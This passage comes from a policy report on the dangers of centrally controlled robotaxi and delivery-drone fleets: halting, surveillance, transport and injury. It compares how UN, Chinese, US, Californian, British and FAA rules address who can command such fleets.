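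Baidu had still not published the cause by September. A complete loss of the back end should have stopped every Apollo Go car on the road, and Wuhan had more than 1,000 Apollo Go cars in late 2024. Perhaps the police count was far too low, many cars were parked, or only some lost their connection. Without Baidu's records, it is impossible to tell whether the fault came close to stopping the whole fleet or could never have spread further.

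The business was disrupted for much longer than the roads were blocked. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits until the summer, according to San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026). Huxiu's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国？* (2026) reports that around the time of Baidu's November results, months after the partial reopening, local officials were still describing road tests to prepare for a staged commercial return.

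### How few cars it takes

Both stoppages were far below the density at which Manhattan's street network split into disconnected parts in the model, but they still delayed an ambulance, obstructed fire crews and caused collisions. One reason is that the dark traffic lights made San Francisco's cars stop at junctions, which the model leaves out, rather than at random. The other is that an ambulance crew needs one particular street to be clear, even if the rest of the network is open.

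For emergency services, the harm starts with the first stopped car and rises with each additional one, until at some much higher density the whole road network fails. A deliberate halt could be worse than San Francisco's blackout because the cars might be unable to resume driving by themselves. People had to retrieve cars about 63 times that day. If all 1,200 cars around the city needed retrieving, there would be about 19 times as many retrievals.

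Passengers would also be affected. At about 24,000 rides a day lasting perhaps 15 to 20 minutes each, roughly 300 of those cars have a rider aboard on average, and more at busy times. Most riders could get out. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the engineering definition of a safe stop should include a minimum standard. The ring road in Wuhan shows why, since a passenger in a stationary, unlocked car can still be in danger.

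### How much a fleet could see

At Waymo's present mileage, one of its cars passes an average point in San Francisco about every 15 minutes. If the cars come at random, the chance that at least one passes during an event lasting *t* minutes is 1 − e^(−*t*/15), which is 28 per cent for a five-minute event and 98 per cent for an hour-long one. On a quiet street with a tenth of the average number of passes, the figures drop to 3 and 33 per cent. With five times as many cars, the chance for a five-minute event on an average street would rise to 81 per cent.

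These are upper limits on what the recordings would show. A parked van may hide the event, the face may be too small to recognise, and Waymo deletes some footage before anyone asks for it.

Coverage is much thinner elsewhere, so a robotaxi fleet can watch a city where it is dense but not yet a whole country. In an average week last spring, Waymo drove 3.9 million miles, slightly too few to cover every public road in the United States once. Huxiu reports that Apollo Go had driven more than 390 million kilometres by the end of October 2026, but that total is spread over several years and many cities. In the third quarter it drove 34 million kilometres, an average of about 12,000 a day in each of its 30 cities, compared with about 320,000 a day for Waymo in and around San Francisco.

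Trip records may reveal more than the cameras do. Waymo fulfilled about 3.7 million trip requests in California in the last quarter of 2025, based on figures in Robotaxi Tracker's *CPUC Quarterly Reports*. Each trip has a time, a starting point and a destination tied to an account. Such records can show where someone sleeps, worships or sees a doctor, without anyone having to search through video. Removing the names would not help much. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four approximate times and places were enough to single out 95 per cent of them.

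Searches of footage after a crime are well documented, but continuous tracking of a person through a robotaxi fleet is conjecture. Outsiders would be unlikely to notice such tracking, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that it hasn't happened than it is for halting.

### Moving people and goods

Robotaxis would add modest transport capacity. A fleet of 1,200 cars with three passengers in each holds 3,600 people, as many as 72 buses with 50 seats. If an evacuation needs a 30-mile round trip and each car can drive about 200 miles on a charge, each could make six trips and carry 18 people, so the fleet could move about 21,600 people before recharging. That would greatly help a town, but moving the 100,000 people in New Orleans who had no car when Katrina struck would take five charges per car, and a disaster may cut off power to the chargers.

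The cars are even worse at moving supplies. An ordinary electric car can carry perhaps half a tonne, including its passengers, and a robotaxi's sensors and computers use up some of that. A fully loaded American articulated lorry carries about 20 tonnes, the same as 40 cars. An army or a relief agency would find a few dozen driverless trucks far more useful for this than a city's robotaxis, as long as the trucks had approval and maps for the roads it needed.

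These figures mostly describe benefits, but the same journeys could be harmful if the vehicles carried prisoners, or soldiers sent to suppress a protest. The small capacity limits that harm too. A government whose bus drivers will obey orders also gains little from robotaxis.

The most alarming misuse would be taking a passenger somewhere against their will. A false trip assignment might start such a journey, but whoever sent it would also have to override the door release and the controls for ending the ride, and keep the passenger from calling for help by phone. No one is known to have done this deliberately.

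### Injuring people

Individual drivers have killed dozens of people with ordinary vehicles. A man driving a 19-tonne lorry killed 86 people in Nice in July 2016, and a car driver killed 35 in Zhuhai, in southern China, in November 2024. Most such attacks kill far fewer people or nobody. The drivers in these attacks were willing to steer at people, whereas a robotaxi's software is designed to avoid hitting them.

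A car's speed strongly affects how dangerous it is. The AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety estimated in 2011 that a pedestrian struck at 23 miles per hour had a 10 per cent risk of dying, and one struck at 42 miles per hour had a 50 per cent risk. Tesla limits remote driving to 10 miles per hour, well below both speeds. A robotaxi driving itself goes as fast as other traffic, and Waymo's cars travel at 65 miles per hour on some freeways. The danger is therefore greatest when the car's own software is driving, which is also when the most safeguards apply.

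An intruder or insider would have to get altered driving software past the signature check, the company's tests and the staged release. Waymo also describes independent backup systems for avoiding collisions, but it is not publicly known whether a single signed update could alter both the main software and the backup. If it could, the backup would protect against a fault in the main software but not against someone who controls the signing process.

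The one relevant simulation starts with most of these protections removed. *Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) modelled nine cars following one another in a single lane at up to 22 miles per hour. It assumed that an attacker had corrupted both the messages between the cars and the cars' own sensors. False data that made a car speed up caused it to hit the car in front, while false data that made a car slow down caused only delays of about 4 to 11 seconds.

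Silwal and colleagues conclude that making cars accelerate is much more dangerous than making them brake, but this result follows from their assumption that every car behind a braking one reacts instantly and perfectly. In Wuhan, robotaxis that stopped on fast roads caused collisions when human drivers approached from behind. The simulation also applies poorly to current robotaxis, which use their own sensors to keep their distance and do not depend on messages from the car ahead.

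Senator Markey's fear of thousands of cars used as weapons is therefore conjecture, and no published study estimates how many people such an event would kill. Multiplying the toll of a past attack by the size of a fleet would give a meaningless number, because some cars would be charging, many would soon crash or get stuck, and people would leave the streets once they understood what was happening. But an operator might not be able to end the attack with a stop command, because software altered to cause harm could also ignore such commands. Even a small fraction of a large fleet could kill more people than any single driver has.

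### Comparing the four uses

The table applies the four uses to about 1,200 robotaxis in and around one city.

| Use | Best evidence | Possible scale | How long the harm lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halting | Two accidental stoppages and a traffic model | Delays across the city and some blocked emergency vehicles | Hours for traffic, permanent for a patient reached too late |
| Watching | Police searches of recordings | Most hour-long events on busy streets, and millions of trip records a year | As long as anyone keeps a copy |
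| Transport | Seats, range and payload | About 3,600 people at a time | Depends on who the passengers are |
| Injury | Attacks by human drivers and a nine-car simulation | Unknown | Permanent |

A city should plan first for a halted fleet, because that has already happened. Surveillance is probably the next most likely harm, since people with lawful access already do a limited form of it. Deliberate injury is the least likely but could easily be the worst. A company has no past cases to help it judge how much to spend on preventing such injury, but the potential loss of life justifies strong protection for software updates even if the chance is very small.

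### Delivery drones

Drones are less dangerous than cars in most of these ways because they are much lighter. Delivery models typically carry between one and four kilograms. A 10-kilogram drone at 60 miles per hour has about a fiftieth of the energy of a two-tonne car at 30. The drone could still kill someone it hit, and unlike a car it can reach people who are nowhere near a road.

In October 2025 two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Arizona, one shortly after the other. Nobody was seriously hurt. The accident shows how aircraft with the same software can repeat the same mistake, though a fleet-wide failure would involve far more than two collisions.

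People fear a misdirected drone fleet mainly because armies now use small drones as weapons in great numbers. Staff at the base load each delivery drone, so somebody who took over the back end could change where it flew but could not remotely put anything dangerous on board. Mass harm with drones would therefore require people at the bases as well as access to the servers. A robotaxi fleet lacks that protection, because a car is heavy enough to be dangerous even when empty.

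Delivery drones are also of limited use for watching people. Wing has said that its aircraft use their camera for navigation and do not send live video. The drones fly over back gardens that robotaxis cannot see, but they make far fewer journeys than robotaxis and spend little time over any one place. The camera drones that police forces, builders and hobbyists buy from DJI are much better suited to surveillance.

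Grounding a drone fleet is usually harmless. Amazon stopped its American drone deliveries for about two months in early 2025 to change the aircraft's software after crashes at a test site, and its customers got their parcels by van. Medical deliveries are the exception. A 2022 study of Zipline's service in Rwanda by Marie Paul Nisingizwe and colleagues found that drones brought blood to hospitals in about 50 minutes on average, at least 79 minutes faster than by road. If someone halted that fleet, hospitals could still send a car, but a heavily bleeding patient might die before it returned.

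## Whether road vehicle rules reach control of a fleet

Most rules for road vehicles cover the vehicle itself, including its brakes, lights and steering and, more recently, whether its software drives safely and resists hackers. A fleet could meet all of these rules and still carry out a harmful order, because a command that sends 800 cars to one district doesn't make any single car drive badly. To govern control of a fleet, a rule would have to cover the people and servers that issue such commands. A few rules do, mostly in passing, and the most direct is a California law written for emergency crews.

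### The UN rules on hacking and updates

The most widely applied rules come from a UN forum in Geneva, where governments agree technical standards for vehicles under a 1958 treaty. Countries in the treaty generally approve each new type of vehicle before anyone may sell it, and accept one another's approvals. The treaty's Regulation 155 on cybersecurity and Regulation 156 on software updates took effect in January 2021. The European Union has applied both to all new cars, vans, lorries and buses since July 2024.

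Under Regulation 155, a maker must show that it has a working system for managing cyber risk throughout a vehicle's life. The system must include ways to find threats, test defences, watch for attacks, respond to them and manage risks from suppliers. A national approval authority, such as Germany's KBA, or a testing firm working for it audits the system and issues a certificate valid for up to three years. The maker must also show, for each type of vehicle, that it has assessed the risks and protected against them. Compliance can be expensive for older designs. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 rather than rework its electronics.

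An annex to Regulation 155 lists threats that makers have to consider, and several concern a whole fleet. They include intruders who reach vehicles through back-end servers, stolen signing keys, and staff who abuse their access to those servers. Makers must have controls that minimise the risk from such staff, but they choose which ones. An approval authority could accept a rule like Tesla's, under which two people sign each update, or something weaker. An order from the chief executive would probably not count as abuse, since the staff who carried it out would have the company's permission.

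Regulation 155 imposes duties on vehicle manufacturers. A ride-hailing platform that only books trips needs no approval under it, although false bookings on such a platform were enough to jam traffic in part of Moscow.

Regulation 156 requires vehicle makers to protect updates from tampering, ensure that vehicles can install them safely, and record which software each vehicle has. Before releasing an update, the maker decides whether it affects anything the authority has approved, such as the brakes. If it does, the authority must approve the change first; otherwise, the maker can release the update without asking. The authority audits this procedure but does not normally inspect the code, so a dishonest company could describe a harmful change as a minor one.

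Neither regulation limits a maker's own connection to vehicles it has sold. Both protect that connection against outsiders, but they do little for a city that distrusts the maker. Norway applies both regulations, so the new Yutong bus that Ruter tested in 2025 very probably complied with them. Ruter still found a connection through which Yutong could in theory stop the bus.

Vehicle makers must report on attacks to the authority at least once a year, but a yearly report is of little use during an attack. NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity directive, requires the companies it covers to give a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident. It covers larger vehicle makers, but its categories do not clearly include robotaxi operators.

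The United States, Canada and China are not parties to the 1958 treaty, as CTV News reports in *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The two regulations therefore do not bind makers in the United States and China, which have nearly all of the world's robotaxis. Australia belongs to the treaty but doesn't issue type approvals, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

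### The 2026 regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026 the same forum approved what *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. Governments voted on two matching texts, Regulation 185 under the 1958 treaty and Global Technical Regulation 26 under a 1998 treaty that includes the United States and China.

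Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July the United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members that the regulation would count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them objected within six months. To block it, 13 of the 62 members would have to object by the end of January 2027. This is unlikely, because more than half of the members took part in the June vote and all of them voted in favour.

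Members of the 1998 treaty have more freedom. Each is expected to start bringing the text into its national rules, but a country that decides it can't do so need only explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026).

The rules apply to vehicles that drive themselves but may need a person to take over (Level 3), and to more automated ones, including robotaxis (Level 4). They contain few fixed tests. Instead, a maker must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver (Inside Global Tech, *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). The maker also needs a system for managing safety within the company, and must keep monitoring its vehicles after they go on sale.

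Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, told the US regulator, NHTSA, that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The comparison is of almost no use for control of a fleet, because no human driver can halt 4,000 vehicles at once and so there is no human standard to hold an operator to. A regulator could still ask a company to show in its safety case how it prevents a false order from reaching the whole fleet. But NHTSA's notice summarised the draft under six headings, from the driving task to monitoring after sale, and none of them was about who may issue commands.

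The text is also vague about remote staff. In April, researchers at WMG, part of the University of Warwick, pointed out that it refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only "remote termination" (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). They asked for separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. The drafting group had not agreed on definitions. According to a later proposal for the accompanying guidance, "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" were not meant to differ, and in both cases the vehicle keeps doing all of the driving (summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*).

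*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which sets EU approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines a remote intervention operator, who may do from outside the vehicle what an operator on board could do, but may not drive it. This definition limits what one person can do to one vehicle, but does not govern who may change the software or dispatching rules for the whole fleet.

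Mutual recognition of approvals creates another gap. Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities also applied to countries that accept another country's approval. Britain's representative replied that it applied only to the authority that had granted the approval. Under that paragraph, a city with doubts about a fleet approved abroad would have to rely on the foreign authority that approved it.

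Some of this may change. In November, seven parties including China, the EU and the United States proposed a second phase of work on the regulation. They aim to have the first draft amendments ready by January 2028 and the last by January 2029.

### China's permit freeze

Robotaxi companies in China need official permission to operate, so regulators could respond to the stoppage in Wuhan on 31 March 2026 without a new law. In April they stopped issuing new licences. S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses* reports that the pause applied to autonomous-driving pilots nationwide, prompted reviews across the industry and lowered the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies. San Vicente reported that the authorisations were back in force by 23 July.

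Few regulators elsewhere could have paused a whole country's robotaxi expansion so quickly. But the freeze also held back companies whose cars were not involved in the Wuhan stoppage, and halting new licences does not by itself change how anyone controls the cars already in service. Regulators also resumed licensing before Baidu had published the cause of the stoppage. They may have learned it privately, but other operators and cities could not check whether their own fleets had the same weakness.

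### The mandatory standard and its "deactivation override"

China's first mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and Level 4 vehicles, GB 44721-2026, takes effect on 1 July 2027. The ministry of industry had already published a draft with the same starting date in February, so the standard can't have begun as a response to Wuhan (*China drafts new safety standards for autonomous driving systems* (2026)). According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an unofficial English guide compiled with the help of AI models, the ministry states that the standard covers the core technical requirements of the UN's global regulation and adds national ones. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reports that makers will have to test their systems in simulation, on test tracks and on roads.

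When the ministry announced the standard in August, *China draws up safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (The Straits Times, 2026), a news agency report, described "a mandatory deactivation override". This could mean a control that lets a person in the car end automated driving, or a switch that lets the authorities disable cars remotely. A remote switch would let the Chinese state stop every new robotaxi in the country.

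The evidence suggests that the control is for the person using the car. The same report says vehicles must have safe procedures for activating and deactivating automated driving, and quotes the ministry's aim to "prevent risks of misuse or abuse". The ministry's outline lists "exit" from automated driving alongside activation, the driving task and the user interface. None of these accounts mentions a switch for the authorities. However, this is an inference from descriptions of the standard, and it doesn't settle who would use the control in a robotaxi that carries only passengers. TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance, so the operator's staff may have some role.

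### Other Chinese rules

Chinese rules on software updates affect control of a fleet more directly. Since August 2021, the ministry has barred makers from adding or changing automated driving functions over the air without official approval. In principle, this means a company's owner can't change how the whole fleet drives without agreement from someone outside the company. It also gives the state influence over what the software does, so only people who trust the state would consider it a safeguard. China also has its own counterparts to UN Regulations 155 and 156, which makers have had to meet since July 2026 when applying for approval of a new vehicle type.

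A proposed revision of China's road traffic law, which the legislature published for comment in August 2026, would go further. It would let authorities order a maker to suspend or end the use of an automated driving system that endangers road safety, and it would forbid unauthorised changes to automated driving functions. This would not give the authorities a remote switch either, because the company would have to carry out the order, but the order could have the same effect on a robotaxi fleet within hours.

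Some local rules limit how many driverless vehicles each remote worker can oversee. In October, Shanghai required one remote safety officer for each driverless test or demonstration vehicle by default, but allowed one officer for up to three vehicles with approval. Jiangmen has a similar limit. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for 3,000 cars in February, or about one for every 43 cars, while Shanghai's loosest ratio would have required 1,000 assistants.

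A low ratio of cars to officers limits how many cars one careless or dishonest officer can affect, if the software enforces it. But the company also has to give many more people remote access, and an intruder might steal any of their accounts. That access can include taking over a vehicle through a cloud platform, as a Chongqing law in force since November expressly provides.

Shanghai also requires companies to send staff to a stranded driverless vehicle within 15 minutes. That rule would have helped the passengers stuck in Wuhan, though a company that can reach one car in time might not be able to reach 100 at once. National regulators have begun drafting a mandatory standard under which vehicles and company platforms would send data on safety events to a national supervision platform. Officials could then learn of a fleet-wide fault much sooner than they would from a company's announcement.

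### American recalls

In the United States, makers certify that their own vehicles meet the federal standards rather than submit them for approval. NHTSA investigates defects after the vehicles are on the road. A company that finds a safety defect must tell the agency within five working days and repair the vehicles free of charge. If the company refuses, the agency can order a recall.

A weakness that lets in hackers can count as a defect, as the recall of 1.4 million vehicles after the Jeep hack showed. The way a company manages its fleet is much harder to fit into the same law, because a defect is a fault in a vehicle or its equipment. If a company lets one person halt all of its cars, there may still be nothing wrong with any of the cars. A recall also does not by itself take vehicles off the road. Waymo, for example, kept driving near schools during its school-bus recall.

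The agency has once used an exemption to regulate control of a whole fleet. In February 2020 it let Nuro, an American developer, put small delivery vehicles on the road without mirrors and some other equipment meant for human drivers. One condition was that Nuro be able to order all the vehicles to stop safely if either Nuro or the agency found that they posed an unreasonable risk.

NHTSA could attach similar conditions to other exemptions, such as the one Hong reported in August 2026, which allows Zoox to carry paying passengers in vehicles without manual controls. But a company needs an exemption only if its vehicle doesn't meet the ordinary standards. Waymo's Jaguars have steering wheels and pedals, so the agency can't use an exemption to impose conditions on them.

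This opening may also narrow as the standards change. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) reports that some companies want NHTSA to revise its requirements for manual controls, and that on 3 June the agency published 14 rules removing text it considered obsolete. If a robotaxi without a steering wheel could meet the ordinary standards, its maker would no longer need an exemption, and NHTSA could no longer attach conditions to one.

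### Attack reports and the missing federal statute

A 2021 order requires operators to report certain crashes to NHTSA, and the agency is seeking to renew this requirement in a streamlined form. Under the order, operators would not have to report an intruder who sent a fleet across a city without a collision. Consumer Reports wants companies to state in each report whether remote staff were involved, which would also help investigators identify a crash that began with a bad remote instruction.

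Investors may hear of an attack first. Companies listed on American stock exchanges, including Tesla and Waymo's owner, Alphabet, generally have to disclose a cyberattack within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning it would matter to a reasonable investor. Alphabet might not have to disclose an intrusion that frightened a city but cost the company little.

The main federal rule based on who controls a car's software, rather than on how the car behaves, is the Commerce Department's ban on Chinese and Russian car software. Congress has passed no general law on automated vehicles. The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026, a House bill that had not passed by midyear, would require developers to prepare a safety case and would restrict what states may regulate. Consumer Reports opposes weakening states' authority. In its December 2024 survey, 52 per cent of American adults thought their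 local government should keep the power to decide whether autonomous vehicles may use local roads, and 21 per cent thought it should not.

A safety case would improve on certification alone if someone outside the company examined it. Consumer Reports warns that without outside examination it could become a documentation exercise. The bill's restriction on the states could also weaken control of fleets more than its safety case strengthens it, because in the United States only state rules let an official intervene in a fleet quickly.

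NHTSA is rewriting its voluntary guidance. It will take comments until at least July 2027 on chapters that may cover dealing with emergency crews and managing safety within a company, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Companies could ignore the new guidance unless a state made it compulsory.

### California's permits

A robotaxi company in California needs a permit from the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to put driverless cars on the road, and another from the utilities commission to carry paying passengers. An agency that can withdraw a permit has power over the whole fleet, regardless of how safe each car is.

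On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, then Waymo's main rival. The Cruise car struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. On 24 October the California DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits with immediate effect, stating that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about them. Cruise stopped driverless service across the country two days later. Its federal recall of 950 cars began in November, about two weeks after the state suspension had taken the cars off California's streets.

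California's cybersecurity rules are weaker. Companies must declare that their cars can detect and respond to cyberattacks, intrusions and false commands, in line with industry best practice. Hong adds that they must show they can safely monitor, update and maintain their fleets while complying with federal cybersecurity guidance, which makes that voluntary guidance a condition of the state permit.

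This rule mentions false commands, so it comes closer to addressing fleet control than most vehicle rules do. But the car does the checking, and it cannot detect a stolen password or a bad motive behind a properly authenticated command. Hong points out that these rules also did not prevent the San Francisco prank, which relied on genuine orders.

### Orders to leave an area

Since 1 July 2026, Californian emergency officials have been able to send a robotaxi company an emergency geofencing message that marks out an area. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid that area. The state legislature passed the law, Assembly Bill 1777, in 2024 after years of complaints from San Francisco's fire department about robotaxis at emergency scenes.

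This is a zone change, one of the five ways to command a fleet, but now someone outside the company can start it. If a gas main explodes, for example, a fire commander marks ten blocks and the operator closes them on its map. Cars heading there take another route or end the trip outside the closed area, and cars already inside drive out. The commander doesn't have to know which companies have cars nearby or where the cars are, and never gets control of a car.

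During the December 2025 blackout, San Francisco's dispatchers mostly waited on hold when they called Waymo's hotline. California now requires companies to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

An order would have solved only part of the problem that night. The two-minute limit applies to how long the company takes to instruct its cars, but some of Waymo's cars were waiting at junctions for remote staff to reply. Those cars would have received the new boundary and stayed where they were. The order would still have stopped other cars from entering the area, which would have kept the queue for remote staff from growing.

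Outside control of this kind also needs protection. Someone who could forge these messages could empty a district of robotaxis, although that would do far less harm than halting them there. An official could also misuse a genuine order, for example to keep the cars' cameras away from a police operation. A public record of who gave each order and why would discourage such misuse without slowing anyone down in an emergency.

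### Britain's unfinished regime

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of it needs detailed regulations before it can work. The government planned to allow pilot passenger services from spring 2026 and to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. In *UN automated driving regulation*, Gardner (2026) expects the new UN rules to help by providing a common approach to safety, approval and data recording.

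The Act regulates companies as well as vehicles. One company must take legal responsibility for how each type of self-driving vehicle drives. That company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. If nobody in the vehicle is responsible for it, as in a robotaxi, a licensed operator must also oversee its journeys. Ministers can fine either company or suspend its permission, and giving false safety information is a crime for which senior managers can go to prison. Local taxi authorities must consent before a company runs a taxi-like pilot in their area.

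Licensing the operator comes closer than the UN or American rules to addressing Bryant Walker Smith's point that safety depends on whether the company is trustworthy. The operator's licence is a natural place to require two people to approve a fleet-wide command, or to make the company report a new controlling shareholder. Ministers could write both requirements into the regulations, but the Act includes neither.

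### Five questions about control

The table's remote stop column shows whether an official can have a running fleet halted or moved. The last column shows whether a regulator has a say when control of the company changes. For the private-power view, the checks in this last column are the weakest, because they mostly apply to foreign buyers, and the merger that would give Elon Musk a majority of Tesla's votes is between two American companies.

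| Jurisdiction | Update approval | Attack reporting | Remote stop | Insider controls | Change of owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, under UN rules | Only for changes that affect an approved system | Yearly to the approval authority, and 24 hours under NIS2 where it applies | No direct power, but authorities can withdraw approvals | Required for servers, but the maker chooses them | No vehicle rule, though states may screen foreign buyers |
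| China | Required for automated driving functions | Under general cybersecurity law | Draft law would allow orders to suspend use | Part of the required cybersecurity system | No vehicle rule, though the state may screen foreign buyers |
| United States, federal | None | Crashes, defects and attacks that matter to investors | Only as a condition of an exemption | Voluntary guidance | Screening of foreign buyers, and the ban on Chinese and Russian software |
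| California | Only for changes beyond what the permit covers | No separate duty for attacks without a crash | Two minutes to direct cars out of an area, and immediate permit suspension | No specific rule | Only if a permit passes to another company |
| Britain | UN rules, with more detail due by late 2027 | Detail due by late 2027 | Ministers can suspend permission | No specific rule in the Act | The company must remain of good repute, but no specific approval |

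## Whether aviation rules reach control of a drone fleet

States control access to their airspace more tightly than access to public roads, and an aircraft may fly only on terms that the state sets. Under the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty behind international aviation law, every country has "complete and exclusive sovereignty" over its airspace. Pilotless aircraft need special permission to fly over another country, and governments must ensure that these aircraft are "so controlled as to obviate danger to civil aircraft".

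Commercial operators also need the state's approval. Wing, Zipline and Amazon deliver parcels in the United States under the same kind of certificate as a small charter airline. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can suspend or revoke that certificate immediately in an emergency. The company can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), but it stays grounded unless the NTSB decides, within days, that there was no emergency. The FAA can also ground a whole type of aircraft, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX for 20 months from March 2019, after two crashes abroad.

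In an extreme case the regulator can order all civil aircraft to land. The FAA did this across the United States on 11 September 2001, and about 4,500 aircraft landed within a few hours. The order worked because the pilots obeyed it. Most powers in aviation law also depend on obedience, so they are much better at controlling a company that makes a mistake than an intruder or an owner who means harm.

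### Who would answer for a fleet under Part 108

The FAA's ordinary rules for small drones require a certified pilot to fly one aircraft at a time and keep it in sight. A company that wants to fly further needs a waiver, an exemption or an airline-style certificate. In August 2025 the FAA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) proposed standard rules for flights beyond the pilot's sight, known as Part 108. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, the rules would cover drones of up to 1,320 pounds flying no higher than 400 feet.

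Part 108 was still a proposal in early December 2026, so the final text may differ. The White House's regulatory office had been reviewing the final version since 10 July, according to *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026). *FAA Misses Congressional Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reports that Congress's 7 December deadline passed without a rule.

Most of the public argument has been about collisions. More than half of the roughly 3,100 comments discussed a plan to make some crewed aircraft that do not broadcast their position give way to drones. In January 2026 the FAA's *Normalizing Unmanned Aircraft Systems Beyond Visual Line of Sight Operations* (2026) reopened the comment period for seven more questions, all about making crewed aircraft electronically visible rather than who may give orders to a fleet.

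The FAA's proposal addresses control of a drone fleet mainly by moving responsibility from the pilot to the company. The company would name an operations supervisor, whom the FAA calls "the final authority" on the safe and secure operation of all its drones, according to Pilot Institute, a training company. Flight coordinators would watch the drones and intervene when necessary. Neither role would require a pilot's certificate.

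This gives the regulator a named person to question, which American robotaxi rules mostly don't do. But it also removes a small safeguard. Today, a pilot is personally responsible for the flight and could lose their personal pilot certificate by following a dangerous order, so they have a good reason to refuse. A flight coordinator would have no certificate to lose and might be fired for refusing.

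Coordinators would also have less control over each aircraft than a pilot has. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports that they would give high-level commands through an automated system instead of flying the drone by hand. Industry groups objected that this effectively rules out traditional piloting. The limited control would make it harder for a dishonest coordinator to fly a drone into something, but it would also leave coordinators fewer ways to rescue a drone whose automation had failed.

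### How many drones, and where

Part 108 would not set a fixed number of drones per coordinator. Manufacturers would state a ratio of drones to coordinators in the manual for each model, and the FAA would consider, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once. According to Nilsson (2025), in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*, a coordinator could not have more aircraft than one person can manage safely in normal and emergency conditions.

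The emergency half of that test is harder to meet. Suppose a manual allows 20 drones per coordinator, so a fleet of 100 needs five people on duty. If each drone needs one minute of attention an hour, each coordinator is busy a third of the time. If a storm makes every drone need two minutes at once, the last drone in each group waits 38 minutes, which is longer than many delivery drones can stay in the air. The drones would have to operate without human help, as Waymo's cars did with mixed success when requests overwhelmed its remote staff in San Francisco.

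Limits on fleet size depend on the type of approval. With a permit, the simpler type, a delivery company could have up to 100 active drones, each weighing no more than 55 pounds loaded. The limit would be 25 drones for surveying and 10 for farming. A company that wanted a larger delivery fleet would need an operating certificate, which involves a fuller review and closer oversight but generally sets no fixed maximum. The permit cap therefore would not limit the largest fleets, but it would ensure that the FAA examined a company closely before its fleet became large.

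The FAA would also have to approve the area in which a company flies. The company would submit the area's boundaries, the approximate number of daily flights and its take-off and landing sites. It could fly over people, but not over large open-air gatherings such as concerts. The approval requirement would put an outside check on zone changes, one of the five command channels, because a company could not lawfully start flying in a new city without it. But the requirement would not physically stop an intruder from sending drones outside the approved area, and the FAA would learn of it from the company's report afterwards.

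### Vetting, break-ins and traffic services

TSA would vet operations supervisors, flight coordinators and some other staff. It could check terrorist watchlists and immigration status, and run a fingerprint-based criminal record search. No federal rule requires this for the people who dispatch robotaxis. The vetting should keep out some people who pose an obvious risk, but it cannot detect an employee with a clean record and a new grievance. It is also unclear whether the vetting would cover the engineers who write and sign the drones' software, even though they have the deepest control over the fleet.

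The cybersecurity duties would apply to operators, manufacturers and traffic-management companies. Crowell & Moring's *Hacker No Fly Zone* (2025) explains that an operator would have to protect its networks, give employees only the access their jobs require, and cancel that access when they leave. The operator would also have to report any unauthorised access to its networks within 96 hours, even if every drone flew normally. This period would start at the break-in, so a company that took a week to notice the intruder would miss the deadline.

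That reporting duty is stronger than anything American robotaxi operators face, but the protective duties are vaguer. Crowell & Moring, a law firm, warns that the proposal sets goals without specifying how to meet them, which leaves "risky room for interpretation". As under the UN's cybersecurity rules for cars, a company could choose weak controls on its own staff, and an order from the owner would not count as unauthorised access.

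Private companies would manage much of the traffic. Before a flight, an operator would share its "operational intent", the blocks of airspace it expects its drone to occupy and when. An automated data service provider would compare this with other operators' plans and identify any overlap, so that one operator could change its route or wait. During the flight, the service could check that the drone was following its plan. An operator could hire a provider or, with FAA approval, act as its own.

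Many companies might depend on the same provider, although it would not steer their drones. Flights near groups of 25 or more people would need an approved way of resolving conflicts between flight plans, so one provider's failure could ground several separate fleets at once. A similar common-cause failure stopped cars in San Francisco and perhaps Wuhan. False data from a provider could be more dangerous than no data, although the drones would also have to detect and avoid other aircraft that broadcast their position. Providers would have to tell the FAA about unscheduled outages and break-ins.

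### Remote ID and closed airspace

Most drones in the United States already have to broadcast a radio signal called Remote ID, which works rather like a number plate. It gives an identification number, the drone's position, height and speed, and the location of its control station or take-off point. Anyone nearby with a suitable phone can receive the signal, but only the authorities can look up the owner. Part 108 would also require Remote ID.

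The FAA originally proposed that drones also send this information over the internet, but dropped that requirement from the final rule in January 2021 after objections about privacy, cost and coverage. As a result, officials cannot use Remote ID to monitor drones in flight nationwide. A police officer has to be within range of a drone to receive its signal, and an intruder who controlled the drone's software might be able to turn off or falsify that signal.

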